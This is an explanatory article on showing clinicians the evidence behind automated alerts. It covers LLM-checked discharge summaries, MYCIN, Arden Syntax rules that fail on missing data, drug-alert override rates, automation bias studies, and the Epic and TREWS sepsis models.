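# Showing clinicians the evidence behind automated alerts: transparency, verification and audit

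## What it means to show the evidence behind an alert

Clinical decision support is hospital software that compares a patient's data with rules, guidelines or statistical models and provides advice. Much of the advice arrives as alerts, or flags, which are automated messages prompting a clinician to look at, reconsider or act on something. An alert may concern a dangerous drug combination, a patient who is getting worse, or a sentence in a medical note that seems to have no basis. The earliest systems, in the late 1950s, applied written rules. Hospitals now also use machine-learned models and large language models (LLMs), which process and generate text.

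Most alerts follow roughly the same path. Data first enter the patient record, the electronic file of notes, test results, orders and medication lists. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a back end that processes the record and a front end that shows alerts and recommendations on the clinician's screen, sometimes with an explanation. The clinician then decides how to respond. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment with a simulated prescribing system, in which an alert appeared after the user entered a prescription, showing a general warning first and then the details. The user could remove the drug, or override the alert by giving a reason and prescribe the drug anyway. The alert also linked to the drug's entry in a standard reference work.

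In an invented case, a 76-year-old woman is going home after treatment for pneumonia. An LLM has drafted her discharge summary, which her family doctor will use to learn what happened in hospital and which medicines she takes. The draft lists apixaban, a blood thinner. A second program checks each statement in the draft against the patient record, and it flags that line with "Apixaban: no supporting evidence found." The discharging doctor can accept the flag and delete the line, which can lead to a stroke if she needs the drug, or override the flag and keep the line, which can make her bleed if she doesn't.

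### Four questions about one flag

A doctor who sees an alert might want to know what triggered it, meaning the data and the rule, score or model judgement that made it appear. She might also ask whether the trigger shown on the screen is the real one, whether the source evidence (the original notes, orders and letters) supports the alert, and how often the alerting system is right in general. Designers tend to call all of this "transparency", but answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

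Suppose a click on the flag opens a panel that reads, "Searched this admission's medication orders for apixaban. Result: none." The doctor can now see what triggered the flag and where the software looked, but she still does not know whether her patient takes apixaban, because a long-term medicine may appear only in an old letter.

The doctor also doesn't know whether the panel is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the flag. If the checker is a fixed rule, the panel can print the rule and its result, and she can read exactly how the flag was produced. If an LLM made the judgement and then wrote a sentence of reasons, that sentence is a second piece of generated text. The model might have marked the line as unsupported because every passage it received was about antibiotics, then produced a sentence about medication orders because such sentences usually accompany such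 verdicts. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, makes the same distinction between a system that a clinician can examine directly and an opaque one that produces a separate account of its output, which then needs checking too. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a clinician, but it may still be unfaithful, and she can't tell which from the screen alone.

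Suppose that the panel is faithful in every detail. The search ran and found no order. But the record also holds a scanned letter in which a cardiologist diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and started apixaban, so the flag is wrong even though the panel describes the search accurately. The reverse can also happen. The panel's reason could be invented and the flag still be right, because the drafting model took the apixaban from a nurse's remark about the patient's husband.

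The checker's track record is separate from the evidence for any one flag. If nine in ten of its flags are correct, the doctor has good reason to read them, but she can't tell from that figure whether this one is wrong. Finding the cardiologist's letter lets her settle this case, but she learns almost nothing from it about the checker's general accuracy.

### What "no evidence found" can mean

The flag reports an absence, and four different situations produce the same message.

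If the patient has never taken apixaban, the statement is false. In that case, the doctor deletes the line, then checks whether a prescription has already gone to the pharmacy, because the error may have spread beyond the summary.

A fact relevant to an alert may be true but unrecorded. For example, a patient may have taken apixaban for two years and told the admitting nurse, who didn't write it down. Searching the record cannot establish whether she takes the drug, so the doctor asks her or phones her pharmacy, then records the answer so that the next search finds it.

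The fact may be unmeasured, meaning that nobody has established it either way. For example, the patient may have been too confused on arrival to list her medicines and nobody went back to ask, or the draft may give atrial fibrillation as the reason for the drug when nobody has recorded her heart rhythm. The doctor then has to gather new evidence by taking the history now or ordering a heart tracing.

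The search may also have missed the letter because it is a scanned image, uses the brand name Eliquis, or is in another hospital's system. The doctor checks for these possibilities and ideally reports any miss to whoever maintains the checker, since the same gap will produce the same false flag for other patients.

These responses take very different amounts of time. Deleting a line takes a second, opening an old letter perhaps a minute, calling a pharmacy longer, and running a new test longer still. The wording of the flag encourages the quickest response, which is right in only one of the four situations. Listing the document types, dates and search terms covered would help the doctor judge whether the search missed something, but would do little to distinguish a false statement from an unrecorded one. Some checkers give three verdicts (supported, contradicted, not addressed), which at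 least distinguishes a conflict with the record from a gap in it. The same caution applies when no flag appears, and Greengrass warns against treating the absence of an alert as evidence that a diagnosis is absent.

### The case for verifiability

In *In Search of Verifiability*, the computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve the decisions a person and an AI make together only to the extent that they let the person check whether the AI's advice is correct. Their standard of success is "complementary performance", in which the human and the AI together do better than either would alone.

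A maze illustrates the argument. If an AI says that a maze has a way out but gives no explanation, a person can either trust it or solve the maze alone, and neither option combines what the two know. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it in moments and solve the maze themselves only if the path is wrong. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. When checking is easy, even a poor adviser helps. In their example, the AI is right 10% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If the person can always tell when the AI is right, the pair reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. This calculation leaves out the time and effort of checking, which is the difficult part in a hospital.

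Most explanations, unlike the path, describe how the model reached its output, often by feature attribution, which divides a score among inputs such as heart rate or age. Fok and Weld see two ways for this to go wrong. The AI may give a credible reason for a bad answer, which reassures the reader, or a bad reason for a good answer, so that the reader either rejects the answer or has to work the problem out from scratch. For a single decision they therefore rank faithfulness below verifiability, though they grant that faithful explanations help people who debug or audit a model. With the apixaban flag, if the panel shows the cardiologist's letter, the doctor can decide whether the flag is right even if the model's account of its own reasoning is false.

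They also concede that checking often works in only one direction. A faulty path through a maze does not prove that the maze has no exit. Likewise, a letter that mentions apixaban can quickly refute the flag, but nothing the checker displays can confirm as quickly that no such letter exists.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanations did not enable verification, and the person and AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In three more, they did outperform both, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. In the remaining five, which covered trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, multiple-choice questions and mazes, the explanations enabled verification and the person and AI together outperformed both. This striking pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and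 Weld themselves decided which explanations enabled verification, and the experiments' results were already public. The only clinical result, on sepsis treatment, is among the 21 failures.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) directly varied the effort needed to check an AI's advice, in five studies with 731 people. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice on hard mazes, but made no difference on easy ones. On hard mazes, they helped more when they were easier to follow. Higher pay for correct answers also helped. People seem to check advice when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task, and when being right is worth something to them.

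An explanation written by an LLM may not help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, giving equal weight to right and wrong answers so that a reader who accepted everything would get no credit for the model's accuracy. Nineteen undergraduates judged competition mathematics answers correctly 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the model's justification. In tests of seven models with other LLMs as readers, the more accurate models tended to write justifications that were less useful for checking, because readers accepted more of the wrong answers. Rewording the justifications did not help, but adding outside information did, such as a fact-check or a comparison with the model's other attempts. The study used mathematics and quiz questions rather than clinical cases, but the finding is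 relevant to anyone who hopes that a better model will make its own alerts easier to check.

### Replies to Fok and Weld

The most direct objection comes from decision theory. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start from the fact that software computes an explanation from the case data and the model's prediction. An ideally rational reader who already has both gains nothing from it:

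R(data, prediction, explanation) = R(data, prediction)

Here R is the best expected result anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. An explanation can therefore benefit real people only by helping them get more from data they already have. It can do that without confirming the answer. For example, a notice that the model is unreliable does not verify anything, but it may prompt the clinician to recheck the record. On this view, verifiability matters only where the explanation directly reveals the true state of affairs.

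Their reanalysis of older experiments partly supports them. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, highlighted words raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, although Fok and Weld class such highlights as unverifiable. But randomly highlighted words raised it by 7 points, so much of the gain may not have come from what the highlights conveyed. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The two groups also use different standards. Guo and colleagues ask whether people do better with the explanation than without it, while Fok and Weld ask whether the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which is much harder to achieve.

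A clinical trial gives the objection more weight. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that averaged the judgements of three LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), although neither cue let them verify a diagnosis. They saw both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the cues' effects.

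Fok and Weld's "only" is therefore probably too strong. A warning can improve decisions by telling people where to look. But someone still has to compare the flag with the source, and Fok and Weld's argument holds for that step because the display affects how long it takes. Medical-device law has a related concept, the clinician's independent review of the basis for a recommendation. Explanations in general have a poor record. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes a well-known experiment in which explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

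### Automation bias and the cost of checking

That last result is a symptom of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a suggestion because a machine made it. This bias causes omission errors, in which the clinician misses a problem because no alert appeared, and commission errors, in which the clinician follows an alert that is wrong. A doctor who deletes apixaban because of the flag, when the patient needs it, makes a commission error.

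Lyell and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students simulated prescribing tasks that each contained one dangerous order. They warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to double-check. With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous order in 49.1% of tasks. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous order and flagged a safe drug instead, the students missed the dangerous order in 77.8% of tasks and dropped the safe drug in 64.3%.

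Experience partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the prescribing experiment, examined how the students used the built-in drug reference. Among those who opened it, reading took up 34% of task time without alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. The share also fell as the number of prescriptions rose, from 33.6% in tasks with three (median time 2 minutes 45 seconds) to 19.5% in tasks with eight (5 minutes 25 seconds). That is very roughly 18 seconds of reading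 per drug in the short tasks and 8 in the long ones. Students who skipped the relevant page made more errors, but 45.9% of those who consulted the page that contradicted a false alert still followed the alert. Readers given a link to a whole reference entry have to find the relevant line themselves, and with eight seconds per drug many will not find it.

More time alone does not eliminate automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training had 75 minutes for six cases, more than 12 minutes each. Those given ChatGPT advice with planted errors in three of the cases still scored 14 percentage points lower than those given advice without them. Clinicians are short of attention as much as time, and explanations also take attention. Gambetti and colleagues reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations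 in clinical decision support and found that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence and often added to their mental load.

Showing the source itself on the screen seems to be a better use of that attention. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 members of the public to judge an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away in the same window. About 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas only 10 to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked links to outside pages. Written explanations reduced checking, with 83% of participants opening every document when they had no explanation and 55 to 57% when they had one. Participants had up to five minutes per claim and no other tasks.

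## Medication alerts that follow written rules

Many drug alerts follow rules that people wrote in advance. For example, if a doctor orders penicillin and the record contains a penicillin allergy, the software shows a warning. The software can display everything that triggered such an alert, so the doctor can see the actual reason for it. But rules often go wrong when data are missing, and clinicians dismiss most of the drug alerts they see.

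### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, advised doctors on identifying and treating bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. According to one rule, if an organism is Gram-negative (the result of a standard dye test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria.

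*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation with MYCIN. The program's 15th question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY. MYCIN displayed the rule it was applying. It listed the conditions already established (the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen) separately from the one it still needed, that the patient had caught the infection outside hospital. If that was also true, the organism probably belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. A second WHY brought up the next rule in the chain, which used the family to identify the organism. The user then typed HOW to find out where the established conditions came from. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN gave the number of another rule. For the Gram stain, it printed "You said so"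 and the number of the question the user had answered.

These answers came from a record that MYCIN kept as it ran, which its designers called the history tree. Each point in the tree held a goal, such as identifying the organism, along with the questions and rules the program had tried and the reason any rule had failed. The program could therefore explain why it had not reached a conclusion by listing what had blocked the relevant rules. The designers built every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function a fill-in-the-blank English phrase, so nobody had to write a separate explanation that might stop matching the rule.

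MYCIN's explanations went no further than its rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues that such rules are condensed versions of underlying disease models, and that only this deeper knowledge can justify them. A doctor who typed WHY could learn that MYCIN was using where the patient caught the infection, but not why an infection caught outside hospital suggests gut bacteria, so she had nothing in MYCIN to check the rule against if she doubted it.

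### Arden Syntax

Arden Syntax, a standard language for alert rules, has fields for some of that missing support. It grew out of a 1989 meeting where researchers sought a way for hospitals to share rules. Pryor and Hripcsak (1993), in *The arden syntax for medical logic modules*, describe each rule as a text file with labelled fields. One group of fields records the rule's author, its version and the person at the hospital who takes responsibility for its use. Another gives the rule's purpose and the relevant literature. The rest specify the data to fetch, the event that starts the rule, the condition to test and the message to send.

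HL7, a standards body for health data, published the current version, *The Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems, Version 3.0*, in 2023. It includes an explanation field, which software can show to a clinician who asks why an alert appeared. Rule writers can label each citation as supporting or refuting the rule, so readers can also see contrary evidence. But citations are optional, and rule writers may leave even the required text fields empty. The standard's own sample rules for penicillin allergy and gentamicin dosing have no citations.

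The explanation field also lacks the main strength of MYCIN's WHY, because the rule's author types it in advance and nothing ties it to the logic. For example, another of the standard's samples monitors kidney function in patients on gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys. According to its explanation field, the rule warns the clinician when creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is above 2.0 and has risen by more than 20%. The rule stores the earlier result as "baseline_creatinine", but the comparison uses "serum_creatinine", which the rule never assigns a value. Arden treats such a name as "null", meaning unknown, so the comparison can never be true and the rule, as printed, would never warn anyone about rising creatinine.

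This is a demonstration rule, and a hospital would probably catch the error in testing. But a clinician who read only the explanation would believe that the software checked for kidney damage. An engineer could find the error by reading a dozen lines of logic, which is an advantage of written rules over learned models.

### One digoxin order, four potassium results

Digoxin, a heart drug, can cause dangerous heart rhythms when a patient's potassium is low. Pryor and Hripcsak call a rule warning about this simple but difficult to apply. A doctor reading the chart uses common sense to ignore a sample in which the blood cells have burst or a result from four years ago, and to suspect a laboratory error if the potassium value is 56.6 mmol/L (normal is roughly 3.5 to 5). Software that runs unattended needs instructions for all of these cases in advance.

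Suppose a doctor orders digoxin on the morning of 14 March, in a hospital that counts potassium below 3.5 as low and a result more than seven days old as out of date. The order triggers the rule, which fetches the latest potassium result and the time the sample was taken.

| Latest potassium | What the doctor should see |
|---|---|
| 3.1, today | An interrupting alert: "Potassium 3.1 mmol/L (low), today 06:40. Low potassium raises the risk of dangerous heart rhythms with digoxin. Correct it first, or give a reason to proceed." |
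| 4.2, yesterday | No interruption, only a line beside the order: "Potassium 4.2 mmol/L, 13 March 07:10." |
| 4.2, ten days ago | "Latest potassium is 10 days old (4.2 mmol/L, 4 March). Current level unknown. Order a test?" |
| No result | "No potassium result found in this hospital's laboratory system. Current level unknown. Order a test?" |

The message about the old result includes its value because it may help the doctor. A reading of 4.2 is fairly reassuring if nothing has changed since, but much less so if the patient has started a diuretic, a drug that can lower potassium. The last message names the system searched because another hospital may have tested the patient last week.

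A hurried author might write only this:

```
potassium := read last ({serum_potassium}
    where it occurred within the past 7 days);
if potassium < 3.5 then
    conclude true;
endif;
```

This works for the first two patients, with an alert at 3.1 and none at 4.2. The third patient's result is too old for the seven-day window and the fourth has no result, so both searches return null. Arden cannot determine whether null is below 3.5, and it carries out the "then" part only if the condition is true, so no alert appears for either patient. The doctor sees the same screen as for a patient with normal potassium, with no error message to show that no value was checked.

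Turning the test around produces the opposite mistake. If the rule's author writes "if potassium is at least 3.5, don't warn, otherwise warn", a missing result falls under "otherwise", and the doctor gets a low-potassium warning about a patient with no potassium result. HL7 cautions authors about this mistake and advises them to test whether a value exists before testing what it is. Not all of its sample rules follow this advice. The gentamicin dosing rule calculates kidney function from a creatinine result from the past week and produces no alert if there is none. The monitoring rule does check for a recent result and suggests ordering one if there is none.

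A potassium result can be on file and still be wrong. A value of 56.6 is not below 3.5, so it would not trigger an alert under the short rule. Burst blood cells are harder to deal with, because they leak potassium into the sample and can make a low level look normal. The rule therefore needs a limit for implausible values and access to the laboratory's comments on sample quality. Potassium can also fall after the doctor has placed the order. LIMSWiki's *Arden syntax* page describes three separate rules for digoxin and low potassium at Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York. The rules ran when the system stored a digoxin order, a new potassium result or a new digoxin level.

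### Empty allergy lists

The standard's sample penicillin rule has the same gap. When a doctor orders penicillin, the rule searches for a recorded penicillin allergy and displays it if there is one. If nothing appears, a nurse may have asked the patient on admission and entered "no known allergies", or the list may be blank because the patient arrived unconscious and nobody has asked since.

The nurse's entry of "no known allergies" gives the doctor some reason to go ahead, unlike a blank list, but the patient may have forgotten a reaction or had one since. A better rule would show the entry beside the order, with its date and author. If the list were blank, the rule would interrupt with "Allergy status not recorded. Ask the patient or family before giving penicillin." This works only if the hospital stores "no known allergies" as a separate kind of entry. If staff type it into the ordinary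 allergy list, a rule that only checks whether the list is empty will treat it as an allergy.

Recorded allergies can also be wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* examines whether patients had already received the drug that set off the alert, first for opioids and then for all drug classes. A line such as "Received amoxicillin in 2024, no reaction recorded" would help a doctor judge a penicillin alert better than the allergy entry alone, though she would have to remember that a reaction may have occurred without being recorded.

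### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Clinicians override most warnings about drug interactions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of the 7,098 such alerts for inpatients in 2020. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* cites override rates of up to 90% in earlier work and links these rates to low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistencies between drug databases.

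Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common override reason was "Will monitor as recommended" (33%), followed by "Will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). In about 60% of overrides, the doctor kept the drug but recorded an intention to follow the advice. If they did follow it, the alert worked, even though the override counts as a failure in the statistics. But choosing a reason takes very little effort, so an auditor would have to look for the later blood test or dose change to know whether anyone acted. Override rates also leave out silent failures, like the missing potassium result, because they include only alerts that appeared.

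Judging how many overrides were appropriate is harder. According to the allergy study, some researchers have relied on the reasons prescribers gave, while others checked the chart to see whether the patient then received the drug. The first method depends on the prescriber's own account, and the second confirms that the override took effect but not that it was appropriate. A 92% override rate could therefore reflect bad alerts, bad decisions or both.

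Whether clinicians override an alert seems to depend heavily on its relevance to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers. From 2020 to 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% when the patient had used such painkillers before, but only 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that a patient who had already taken the drug could take it again. That isn't always safe, since long use of these painkillers can cause bleeding or kidney damage. Override figures alone can't establish whether the clinicians were right.

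Better explanations do not help when an alert repeats information the doctor already has. Suppose a woman has taken digoxin and a diuretic together for three years. Each time her doctor renews the prescription, an alert warns that the diuretic may lower her potassium and make digoxin more dangerous. The alert could accurately show its rule, its author and several good studies. But her doctor tests her potassium regularly, and it was a normal 4.4 this morning, so the alert adds nothing. If one alert in 20 matters and each takes 15 seconds to read, a doctor spends five minutes reading for every useful warning. Many doctors stop reading alerts closely, which is known as alert fatigue, and may then miss the one that matters. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment made the opposite mistake by following false alerts, but in both cases people respond without checking.

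AHRQ (2024), the US government's agency for healthcare research, calls the current system of drug interaction alerts "broken" because there is no standard process for evaluating the evidence, too many alerts have no clinical importance, and the screens are badly designed. Only the last problem concerns how alerts are displayed. Researchers often don't know whether an interaction harms patients. *Potentially clinically significant drug-drug interactions in older patients admitted to the hospital* points out that this uncertainty adds to the number of alerts and can discourage doctors from using safe, effective drugs.

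A more promising remedy is to check the patient's circumstances before showing the alert. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021), in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms*, wrote rules that do this and found, using past data, that they could cut interrupting alerts by more than half. However, each condition added to a rule creates another way for missing data to suppress an alert. For example, a rule that suppresses a digoxin warning when potassium is normal needs a potassium result. If the rule treats a missing result as normal, it will hide the warning for patients who haven't been tested.

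### A fluid alert with and without its evidence

Clinicians tend to prefer alerts that show their evidence. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. They also interviewed 11 (six nurses, three physicians and two advanced practice providers). All 57 survey respondents rated transparency as important or very important, but when they rated six features of a new system, they gave the highest score to not disrupting their work (4.47 out of 5).

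The interviewees compared mock alerts from a trial of fluids for patients with infections. In that trial, a machine-learning model identifies patients who may be less likely to die if they receive a balanced salt solution instead of ordinary saline, and an alert suggests changing the order. Unlike the other alerts in this section, this one is triggered by a model, but the doctor still has to choose between her own order and the software's suggestion.

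In one pair of alerts, the first had a brief message and the second had a longer one with a rationale and a link to the research. Seven of the 11 participants preferred the longer version, and two wanted a brief message with a link. One nurse wanted a short message with a link to the studies to read at quieter times. In another pair, one alert had accept and reject buttons, and the other made the change automatically, so the clinician had to cancel it if she disagreed. Ten of the 11 chose the buttons. In the last pair, one alert attributed the recommendation to AI and the other gave only clinical reasons. Eight preferred the alert that did not mention AI.

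These numbers are small, so seven out of 11 is compatible with anything from about 35% to 85% of similar clinicians preferring the longer message. Everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and each pair differed in several ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the link. All the participants worked for one health system, and several of the researchers were also running the fluid trial. Most importantly, nobody treated a patient, so the study did not test whether people would open the link during a shift or make better decisions if they did. Darla and colleagues warn that the designs clinicians prefer may not work best, since busy staff may miss or postpone an optional alert.

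The evidence describes a group of patients, so even a clinician who opened it would also need to see why the model had placed her own patient in that group before she could check the alert. This is harder when the alert doesn't mention the AI. The clinical reasons may be sound, but an alert that gives only those reasons hides the fact that a model selected the patient. The clinician would not know there was a model, so she could not ask about its error rate, as she might want to.

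## Sepsis warnings from a machine-learned score

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* estimates that there are 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis a year in the US, and associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Doctors can easily miss sepsis early on because signs such as a fast heart rate, fever or confusion can have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use machine-learned models that combine dozens of measurements into one risk score and alert staff when the score is high. A doctor who doubts a drug alert can, at least in principle, read the rule behind it. The sepsis score has no written rule, so although the software can show her the measurements and the score, it has no simple way to show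 how one led to the other.

### From measurements to an alert

Older sepsis alerts followed written rules. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes one that appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for widespread inflammation, such as an abnormal temperature or heart rate, and had one sign of organ damage. Clinicians could see why it appeared, but they disliked it. It kept returning for the same patient, and one physician recalled being told, every time they opened the chart, to reorder a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen and helps doctors gauge how serious an infection is. At other hospitals with similar rules, fewer than 20% of flagged patients had sepsis.

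To build a learned model, developers collect the records of past patients, mark those who had sepsis, and let software find the combinations of measurements that best separate the two groups. The most widely used example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the company Epic Systems, which also sells the patient record software that the model runs in. Version 1 is a regression model with fixed weights. The software multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk:

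total = b₀ + b₁ × (heart rate) + b₂ × (lactate) + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The model is proprietary, but anyone with the weights could redo this sum by hand. Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, is harder to follow. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests to the patient's data and corrects some of the errors of earlier trees. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medicines given and procedures. In a given tree, a high lactate may affect the score heavily when blood pressure is low and hardly at all when blood pressure is normal, so lactate no longer has a single weight to look up. Each hospital also trains version 2 on its own patients, so the same patient could get different scores in two hospitals.

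Turning a score into an alert can require a threshold and suppression rules, as the Epic Deterioration Index shows. This related model predicts general decline rather than sepsis. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that a New Jersey hospital group uses a version that reads 31 variables and recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Scores below 30 are green, 30 to 59 yellow, and above 60 red. A red score sends a notification to the phones of the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients who are getting worse. But the software sends nothing if the patient already has intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. If the team receives no notification, the patient's score may be low, or it may be red but blocked by one of these rules.

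### How accurate the scores are

Hospitals widely adopted version 1 of the sepsis model before outsiders had tested it well. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. At the threshold the hospital used, the model flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

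A later study by Kamran and colleagues tested whether the model's warnings were early as well as correct. According to a summary in 2 Minute Medicine, the study followed 77,582 patients, whose scores the software updated every 20 minutes. When the researchers counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before the first sign that clinicians were treating sepsis. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis.

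The model's measured performance also depends on how researchers evaluate it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports earlier AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.83 for version 1. It notes that many studies judge the model once per patient, for example by the highest score of the whole stay. That score may have come after the patient received antibiotics, whereas a nurse who gets an alert has only the score at that moment. According to Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, who would presumably benefit most from a warning.

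Version 2 is clearly better at ranking patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It also found large differences between institutions, a heavy load of alerts, and a low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct).

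A model with a good AUROC can still produce mostly wrong alerts, because sepsis is uncommon. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients develop it, and that a model catches 16 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the other 980. The model then produces 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so 14% of its alerts are right. A nurse would be justified in doubting any single alert, but would still have to find the roughly one in seven flagged patients who needs treatment.

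### What Epic and TREWS put on the screen

Epic supplies a score, and the hospital has considerable control over which score triggers an alert, who receives it and what it contains. Staff at two hospitals with the same Epic model may therefore see quite different things. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* (Becker's, 2024) reports that the response team in New Jersey gets a text message with the main reason for the deterioration alert. A single reason is quick to read on a phone, but staff have to open the patient record to check it or see what else went into the score.

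The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, shows considerably more. Its page in the patient record lists the measurements the model used and their values, with a star beside those that mattered most. The physician then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. Physicians can also order treatment from the same page.

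The software chooses which values to star by replacing each one in turn with the average for the whole patient population and recalculating the risk. It stars the values whose replacement changes the risk most. Clinicians don't see the size of these changes, or whether a starred value raised or lowered the risk. Because the ranking uses the size of the change, a star could in principle mark a reassuring value.

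The most useful design choice in TREWS may be the timing of its alerts. After clinicians gave feedback, the developers made the system wait for a sign of organ damage before alerting anyone. A physician who receives an alert can then find something wrong with the patient, either in the test results or at the bedside. An earlier warning might save more time, but the physician would have nothing to check it against, and Henry and colleagues think clinicians might reject it.

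Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and issued 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. These figures look far better than the Michigan results for Epic's version 1, but the hospitals and the method of deciding who had sepsis were different. Clinicians also made their TREWS evaluations just after reading the alerts, so automation bias may have raised the 38% somewhat.

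The main study of patient outcomes, by Adams and colleagues (2022), focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours with those whose alert was not. After adjustment for severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1). Patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response, so part of the difference may reflect better-staffed wards or more obvious cases. Because both groups had a TREWS alert, the comparison provides considerable evidence about responding quickly but almost none about whether the list of values and stars helped.

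Between October 2018 and April 2019, Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses at a 285-bed hospital, all of whom had used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed that it checked each measurement against a fixed limit, as the old rule had. They used it anyway, and didn't think that knowing the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions. Their trust came from watching the system over time, from colleagues who recommended it, and from studies of its accuracy in patients like theirs. Few had time for the more advanced features, such as the information about which inputs mattered.

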